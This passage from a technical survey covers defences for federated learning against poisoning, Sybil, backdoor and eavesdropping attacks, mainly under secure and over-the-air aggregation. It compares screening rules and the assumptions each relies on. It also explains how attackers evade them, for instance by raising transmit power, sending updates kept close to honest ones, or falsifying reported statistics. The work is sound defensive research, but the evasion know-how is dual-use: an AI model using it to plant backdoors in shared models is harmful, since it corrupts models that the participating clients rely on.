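Like FoolsGold, SybilWall cannot detect a lone attacker. Backdoors also slowly grew stronger as training continued, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping once ordinary accuracy levels off. Adding a median step weakened the backdoors further but reduced accuracy somewhat.

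The method assumes that every device has at least one honest neighbour and that no device can connect to too many others. It also assumes that the attacker lacks the computing power to train a separate model for each Sybil, which would not hold if the attacker rented a data centre.

### When secure aggregation hides the updates

All of these rules require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. In the example, the server would receive only the three sums, −1.0, 1.1 and 1.1. It could not tell that two clients had outvoted D, or exclude them. Fung and colleagues explicitly assume that the server does not use secure aggregation.

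**Proofs about hidden updates.** A client can send a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify a statement about a hidden number without learning the number. In *RoFL* (2021), each client proves that its masked update is within a size limit. Deshmukh explains that the client also sends a commitment, which is a sealed version of its values. The server can add the commitments together to check that the masks cancel.

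These proofs have the same weakness as any size limit, so all five updates in the example would pass. Deshmukh proposes two Sybil attacks on *RoFL* but has not tested them.

*EIFFeL* (2021) allows more general checks than *RoFL* and protects against a server that breaks the protocol, whereas *RoFL* assumes the server follows it. *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) reduces the overhead by checking each update probabilistically instead of in full. *PRoVeFL* (2026) still describes existing methods as often having high overhead, depending on weaker trust assumptions or enforcing only simple limits.

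**Screening on hidden values.** Other protocols calculate Krum's distances while keeping the updates secret. According to *Perfect Privacy for Discriminator-Based Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), two such protocols still show the server the distance between every pair of updates. These distances reveal which clients have similar data, but they disclose far less than the updates would.

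The calculations use whole numbers within a fixed range. *FORTA* (2025) explains that a small range can cause errors, while a large one increases overhead. Non-IID data make the problem harder. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) notes that nearest-neighbour mixing is difficult to combine with strict privacy because the protocol has to find the neighbours without seeing the updates.

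**Inspecting the combined model.** *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (2026) describes a method that keeps training encrypted and occasionally releases the global model with noise added. The operator can test this released model for damage, but the test does not show which client caused it.

The server can decrypt and screen the updates inside a trusted execution environment, a protected hardware area of the kind Google uses for its new training system. Any screening rule works there, including FoolsGold, and the operator sees only the result. This is the most flexible option, but clients have to trust the hardware and the published program. Fung and colleagues point out that putting the protected area on the clients instead would not stop data poisoning.

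The choice depends on whom the clients need protection from. If a factory owns both the machines and the server, hiding updates from the server gains little, so TLS with open screening is the better combination. When clients have good reason to distrust the server and protected hardware is unavailable, the operator should rely mainly on strict enrolment and add size proofs to stop oversized updates.

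### Which rule fails against which attacker

| Rule | Holds against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|
| Size limit, with or without proofs | A few oversized updates | Sybils with updates of normal size; backdoors aimed at rare data |
| Trimmed mean | A minority of Sybils that reverse labels | Half or more Sybils; small coordinated shifts; noise shaped to oppose training |
| Median | A minority of Sybils or dishonest members | Half or more Sybils; small coordinated shifts; two attackers among four clients |
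| Krum and Multi-Krum | Enlarged updates from a minority; with Krum, Sybils that add noise | Near-identical Sybils when honest updates differ widely; updates shaped to resemble honest ones |
| Trusted reference (FLTrust) | Some attacks, even by a majority | Small coordinated shifts |
| Clustering that keeps the largest group | With the best methods, a small minority | A malicious majority |
| EnCAgg | Up to 60% malicious clients on images | Probably an attacker who takes over a client the server trusts |
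| FoolsGold | Any number of near-identical Sybils | A lone attacker; Sybils that add enough noise |
| SybilWall | Many similar Sybils spread over a network without a server | A lone attacker; backdoors in long training runs |

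## Protecting over-the-air aggregation

In over-the-air aggregation, the server receives only the sum of the clients' signals. TLS can still protect the global model when the server sends it to the clients, but it cannot protect the uploads, because their signals have to add together in the air.

### How the signals add up

For each model weight, the server receives

y = Σ h_k · p_k · x_k + z

Here x_k is client k's value, p_k is the factor by which the client scales it before transmitting, h_k is the channel's effect on the signal, and z is noise. The channel changes the wave's amplitude (its strength) and phase (the position of its peaks and troughs). To undo this, each client sets p_k in proportion to 1/h_k.

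| Client | Value | Channel | Scaling factor | Amplitude sent | Amplitude received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 0.5 | 2 | 2.40 | 1.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.1 | 10 | 11.00 | 1.10 |

The server receives 3.10 plus noise and divides by three to get 1.03.

Transmitters have a power limit, so when a client's channel is as weak as C's, either the other clients lower their signals to match it, which makes the noise matter more, or it sits out the round. In a simulation by Azimi-Abarghouyi and colleagues, clients sat out if their channel's power gain was below a fifth of the average, which would exclude about 18% of them in a typical round. These random absences made training on small photographs much less stable. If such swings are normal, the server may also take longer to detect an attack.

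Phase errors can do more damage than weak signals. If B's wave arrives half a cycle late, its peaks meet the other clients' troughs, and the server receives 1.20 − 0.80 + 1.10 = 1.50, for an average of 0.50. At 2.4 GHz, this happens if B moves just 6.25 cm farther from the server.

Clients often estimate their channel from a pilot, a known signal that the server broadcasts, and assume that the channel is the same in both directions. *Decentralized Power Control for Over-the-Air Computation with Phase Noise* (2026) explains that hardware differences break this assumption unless the devices calibrate first. The devices then have to keep recalibrating because their oscillators drift.

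### One client at ten times the agreed amplitude

If B transmits 8.00 instead of 0.80, the server receives 10.30 and the average rises from 1.03 to 3.43. B needs no special equipment for this, because C legitimately uses the same scaling factor of ten.

In a digital upload, the server could detect that B had sent 8.00 and scale it down. With over-the-air aggregation, it cannot identify which client caused the jump, so it cannot limit the size of any client's update. A malicious client trying to replace the global model with a backdoored one can enlarge its update by raising its transmit power. Krum and the median cannot be used either, because they need each client's update separately.

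The server can still check the result. It would detect a weight that jumps from 1.00 to 3.43, but it would probably miss an attacker who moved the weight by 0.05.

### What a listener receives

A listener's channels differ from the server's, so the signals don't arrive at equal strength. If the channels from A, B and C to the listener are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, and the phases are aligned, it receives 0.48 + 0.24 + 1.10 = 1.82. This is a weighted sum of the clients' values, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 1.0. In practice, the phases would also differ, and some values would partly cancel.

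The mixing gives little protection to a client with a listener nearby. If the listener moves close to C and the channel between them improves to 1.0, the listener receives 11.72, of which 11.00 comes from C. Clients with the worst connection to the server transmit at the highest power, so they are the easiest to overhear.

Listeners can also work together. Three listeners in different places receive three different sums of A, B and C, and can solve for all three values if they know the channels. Nordlund, Maßny and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Over-the-Air Computation Against Multiple Eavesdroppers using Correlated Artificial Noise*, note that without receiver noise, cooperating listeners can recover every value exactly if there are as many of them as clients.

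Yan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Secure and Private Over-the-air Federated Learning* that some selection rules can leave only one client in a round, which exposes its update because no others are added to it. As with secure aggregation, the server should require a minimum number of participants.

### Signals from outside the federation

An outsider with a transmitter can add its own signal to the sum without a key or an account. If the honest signals sum to 3.10 and the outsider adds 6.90, the server receives 10.00. With digital uploads, the same interference would corrupt packets, and the server would reject them. *An Overview on Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning* (2022) attributes the vulnerability of over-the-air aggregation to its lack of coding and encryption.

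An outsider can damage the model with random interference. Pushing a particular weight in a chosen direction is harder, because the outsider has to match the clients' timing and phase and know when they send that weight. Planting a backdoor would normally also require the current global model, which an outsider cannot read if clients download it over TLS. Outsiders therefore mainly threaten accuracy, and backdoors are more likely to come from enrolled clients.

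### False channel reports and forged pilots

An attacker may be able to change a client's influence by misleading it about its channel. If client B believes its channel is 0.5 when it is really 1.0, B transmits twice as strongly as it should. The server then receives 3.90, and the average rises to 1.30, even though B followed the protocol.

*Private Wireless Federated Learning with Anonymous Over-the-Air Computation* (2020) considers a server that runs the training correctly but wants to learn about clients' data. The server can get clients to transmit with more power or add less privacy noise by making their channels seem worse than they are. If all clients measure the same pilot, the server can only exaggerate how bad every channel is by the same factor.

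Evidence about forged pilots comes from ordinary radio links. *Random-Training-Assisted Pilot Spoofing Detection and Secure Transmission* (2016) simulates an attacker that sends the same pilot signal at the same time as the real device. This distorts the channel estimate, weakens the real device's reception and improves the attacker's own. The same method could plausibly mislead federated clients, but the paper did not test that.

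A dishonest client might also pretend to have a weak channel. In schemes where all clients match the weakest client's received signal strength, this would make the others turn down their signals and leave the sum noisier.

### Noise that cancels at the server

Clients can hide their values by adding noise that cancels at the server. If the noise from A, B and C arrives there as +3.00, −1.00 and −2.00, it sums to zero and the server still receives 3.10. The listener with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 1.0 receives noise of 1.20 − 0.30 − 2.00 = −1.10, so it measures 0.72 instead of 1.82.

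In the 2025 design by Nordlund and colleagues, the clients share a secret random seed from which each can calculate the noise. The client with the strongest channel, B in this example, sends a signal that cancels the others' noise. If B dropped out, the noise from A and C would no longer cancel.

The simulation had ten clients and five listeners scattered within 100 metres of the server. Without added noise, a listener working alone estimated the sum poorly because the signals reached it out of phase, but listeners who pooled their signals did much better. The cancelling noise removed much of this advantage. It hid the sum almost as well as independent noise from each client, but independent noise also makes the server's result less accurate.

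Nordlund and colleagues measured secrecy by a listener's error in estimating the sum, on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing. This measure reveals little about how well individual clients are protected. A listener who learned one of ten clients' values exactly, and nothing about the other nine, would still score 0.9. The researchers state that they aim to protect the sum, not each client's data, but a single client's update is a more valuable target for gradient inversion than the sum.

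The optimised noise also depends on the channels to the listeners, which are unknown if the listeners stay silent. Clients could instead use random cancelling noise, which requires knowing only their own channels to the server. Poor calibration would harm training before it harmed secrecy, since errors in the channel estimates made the server's result much less accurate but barely changed how well the listeners did.

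Every enrolled client knows the seed, so a single compromised client could pass it to an eavesdropper, who could then subtract the noise if they knew the channels.

Other designs use separate jammers. *Towards Secure Over-The-Air Computation* (Frey, Bjelaković and Stańczak, 2020) proposed a jammer whose signal is stronger at the server than at the eavesdropper, so that the server can remove it. In *Toward Secure and Private Over-the-Air Federated Learning* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), some clients train while others transmit noise. The jamming clients contribute nothing to the model in that round. If the receivers' own noise already gives enough protection, no client has to jam. In the later version of this work, the server prefers jammers close to the eavesdropper and is assumed to know the eavesdropper's channel perfectly.

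### Dummy symbols that expose tampering

The server can detect an outsider's signal if clients send extra symbols whose sum it already knows. *Detecting Active Attacks in Over-the-Air Computation using Dummy Samples* (Nordlund, Chen and Larsson, 2023) sets these dummy symbols to zero and hides them by mixing them with the real data. The clients and server generate the mixing rule, a kind of rotation in many dimensions, from a shared secret.

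With one real value and one dummy, the method works as follows:

1. Each client starts with its value and a zero. Across A, B and C, these add up to 3.10 and 0.
2. Each client rotates its pair by 45 degrees before transmitting, so the server should receive 2.19 and 2.19.
3. An outsider adds 1.00 to the first symbol, making it 3.19.
4. The server reverses the rotation and gets 3.81 and −0.71. The dummy should be zero apart from noise, so the server raises an alarm.

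Without the rotation, an outsider who worked out which symbols were dummies could stay silent during them. The rotation defeats this tactic by spreading any interference over all the symbols, including the dummies.

In a simulation with 100 clients and one outside attacker, each client sent 1,000 real symbols at a time. Five dummies with the shared secret worked about as well as 100 without it. When the attacker used a tenth of the clients' energy to avoid detection, the design without the secret performed much worse, but the design with the secret was unaffected.

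False alarms add up across blocks, as they do across packets when a receiver checks each packet separately. If each symbol carried one weight, a model of 109,000 weights would fill 109 blocks of 1,000 symbols. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per block, about two in three honest uploads would trigger at least one alarm unless the server combined the evidence from all the blocks.

The method does not identify the attacker or recover the honest sum, so an outsider could still stop training by spoiling every round. It also does not protect against a compromised client, which has the secret and can leave the dummies at zero while poisoning the real values.

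### Comparing group sums

The server can regain some ability to screen updates by dividing clients into groups that transmit at different times or on different frequencies. The signals still add up within each group, but the server can compare the group sums. Sifaou and Li (2022), in *Over-The-Air Federated Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, apply a robust aggregation rule to these sums, adding a resampling step beforehand if the clients' data are non-IID.

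One attacker is enough to spoil a group's result. *An Overview on Over-the-Air Federated Edge Learning* says that a rule based on the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the group results, tolerates attackers as long as they number fewer than half the groups. If 100 clients form ten groups, the rule tolerates four attackers, or 4% of the clients, so five fake clients could exceed the limit. More groups would raise the limit, but each group needs its own slot, and smaller groups reveal more about their members.

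Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Resilient Over-the-Air Federated Learning under Zero-Trust Architecture*, try to limit how many groups Byzantine clients corrupt by sorting the clients. Their method, FedSAC, follows the zero-trust principle that no device is trustworthy by default. The server compares group sums with a clean reference update, builds a reputation for each device, and uses these reputations to choose the groups and their weights.

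The simulation had 40 devices, six of them malicious. If the server divided the devices at random into eight groups of five, the attackers would spoil between four and five groups on average. Perfect sorting would confine them to two. FedSAC assumes that the server knows how many attackers there are, but operators rarely have this information. It also needs a clean reference, so it has the same difficulty as other rules that rely on trusted data.

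### Separate uploads for suspicious clients

Ma, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in OTA-FL Systems*, combine over-the-air aggregation with separate uploads. Each client first reports a few statistics about its update, such as its size, its direction and how much of the change falls on a few weights. The server uses them to rank the clients:

- The top 50% transmit together, and the server receives their sum.
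- The next 30% upload separately. The server inspects each layer of their updates, using the sum from the top group as a reference, and accepts those that pass in at least 60% of layers.
- The bottom 20% are left out of the round.

The server also counts how often it has accepted each client and eventually excludes those with unusually low counts.

In the tests, six of 20 clients tried to plant a backdoor in each of 100 rounds, and the clients' data were non-IID. The table gives the backdoor's success rate on small photographs, where chance is 10%.

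| Attack | No defence | Best-effort voting | FedSAC | Two-stage scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged updates of plausible size | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.9% | 10.9% |
| Updates kept close to honest ones | 88.5% | 54.5% | 87.3% | 9.6% |
| Updates pointing the same way as honest ones | 83.1% | 45.2% | 80.3% | 9.3% |
| Changes to rarely updated weights | 76.6% | 31.9% | 76.7% | 11.2% |

Ordinary accuracy stayed between 75.7% and 77.9%, compared with 76.9% without an attack. On news articles, the scheme also reduced the backdoor's success rate to about chance, but accuracy fell from 90.4% to between 85.5% and 88.1%.

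The group sizes help explain FedSAC's poor results. Ma and colleagues divided the clients, six of whom were attackers, into five groups of four and kept the best three groups. With random grouping, only about one group in five would have been free of attackers. Grouping by reputation could have put all six attackers in two groups, but the backdoored updates probably looked too normal for that. In the original best-effort voting, honest clients transmit at full power to outweigh attackers. The version in this comparison instead gave suspicious clients a tenth of the normal weight, so its results may not reflect how well the original works.

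The two-stage scheme's main weakness is that it relies on honest reports. Ma and colleagues assume that an attacker fully controls its training but cannot falsify the statistics it reports, because these pass through a trusted reporting interface. Without that interface, an attacker could report perfect statistics and join the top group, whose members the server never inspects individually. Even an honest report doesn't prove that the client then transmits the same update at the agreed amplitude. The operator would need protected hardware that controls both the report and the radio.

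### What the defences assume

| Defence | Synchronisation | Channel knowledge | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancelling noise | Timing and phase, across all clients | Clients' channels; also the listeners' for the optimised version | Five listeners in tests, without the seed |
| Dummy symbols | Timing and phase, across all clients | Each client's channel | One outsider in tests, without the secret |
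| Geometric median of group sums | Within each group | Depends on the over-the-air method | Fewer than half the number of groups |
| FedSAC | Timing and phase, within each group | Each client's channel | Number known; six of 40 in tests |
| Two-stage scheme | Among the top-ranked clients | Depends on the over-the-air method | Six of 20 in the main tests, all reporting honestly |

The evidence for cancelling noise, dummy symbols, FedSAC and the two-stage scheme comes from simulations. Researchers have tried over-the-air aggregation itself on real radios, but only in small tests of whether it works, not whether it is secure. In *Energy and Spectrum Efficient Federated Learning via High-Precision Over-the-Air Computation* (2022), two clients received their timing signals from the server by cable, which real wireless clients could not do.

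*Broadband Digital Over-the-Air Computation for Wireless Federated Edge Learning* (2022) describes a larger trial, with four clients and a server. A radio beacon triggered the transmissions, and the clients' timing differed by less than two samples. Their frequencies were off by up to 2 kHz, which shifts the phase by half a cycle every 0.25 milliseconds. At the trial's 10 MHz bandwidth, sending 109,000 weights one after another would take about 11 milliseconds. Noise meant to cancel out would need continual phase correction throughout such an upload.

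Some designs avoid the phase problem. In *A Demonstration of Over-the-Air Computation for Federated Edge Learning* (Sahin, 2022), clients transmit on different frequencies to vote for raising or lowering each weight. The server compares the energy it receives on those frequencies, so the clients don't need to know their channels. The model reached more than 95% accuracy on cheap software-defined radios. The two-client prototype in *Timely Parameter Updating in Over-the-Air Federated Learning* used the same kind of vote, with a feedback loop to correct clock drift.

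Voting restricts the values a client can send but doesn't limit its transmit power. Energy grows with the square of amplitude, so a client that transmits at ten times the agreed amplitude would count for roughly 100 votes.

### When the bandwidth saving is worth it

The defences reduce the number of slots that over-the-air aggregation saves. For 20 clients, FedSAC with five groups takes five slots instead of one, and the two-stage scheme takes seven (one for the shared transmission and six for the suspicious clients).

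In many federations, over-the-air aggregation saves too little upload time to matter. At 20 megabits per second, a model of 109,000 weights takes about 0.17 seconds to upload, so seven factory machines need about 1.2 seconds in total. If they train once an hour, over-the-air aggregation would save about a second per round, but the operator would give up encryption and the ability to screen each machine's update.

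With 1,000 sensors on the same channel, separate uploads take almost three minutes, which is acceptable for hourly rounds but not for rounds every ten seconds. Even for ten-second rounds, the operator should first consider selecting fewer clients or shrinking the updates. If the server selects 50 of the 1,000 sensors per round, those 50 can upload separately in under nine seconds.

Over-the-air aggregation makes most sense when many devices in one radio cell have to train faster than they could by transmitting in turn, their data are not very sensitive, and the operator controls both the devices and the site. Privacy from the server is not a good reason to choose it, because secure aggregation also hides individual updates and works with TLS.

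A system that uses over-the-air aggregation should keep separate, encrypted uploads as a fallback. If dummy symbols reveal an outsider's signal, the server can switch to separate uploads for the next round, so that interference can block updates but not alter them. Switching is less useful for catching a compromised client, because the server has to announce the type of upload beforehand and the client can behave well whenever the server can inspect its update.
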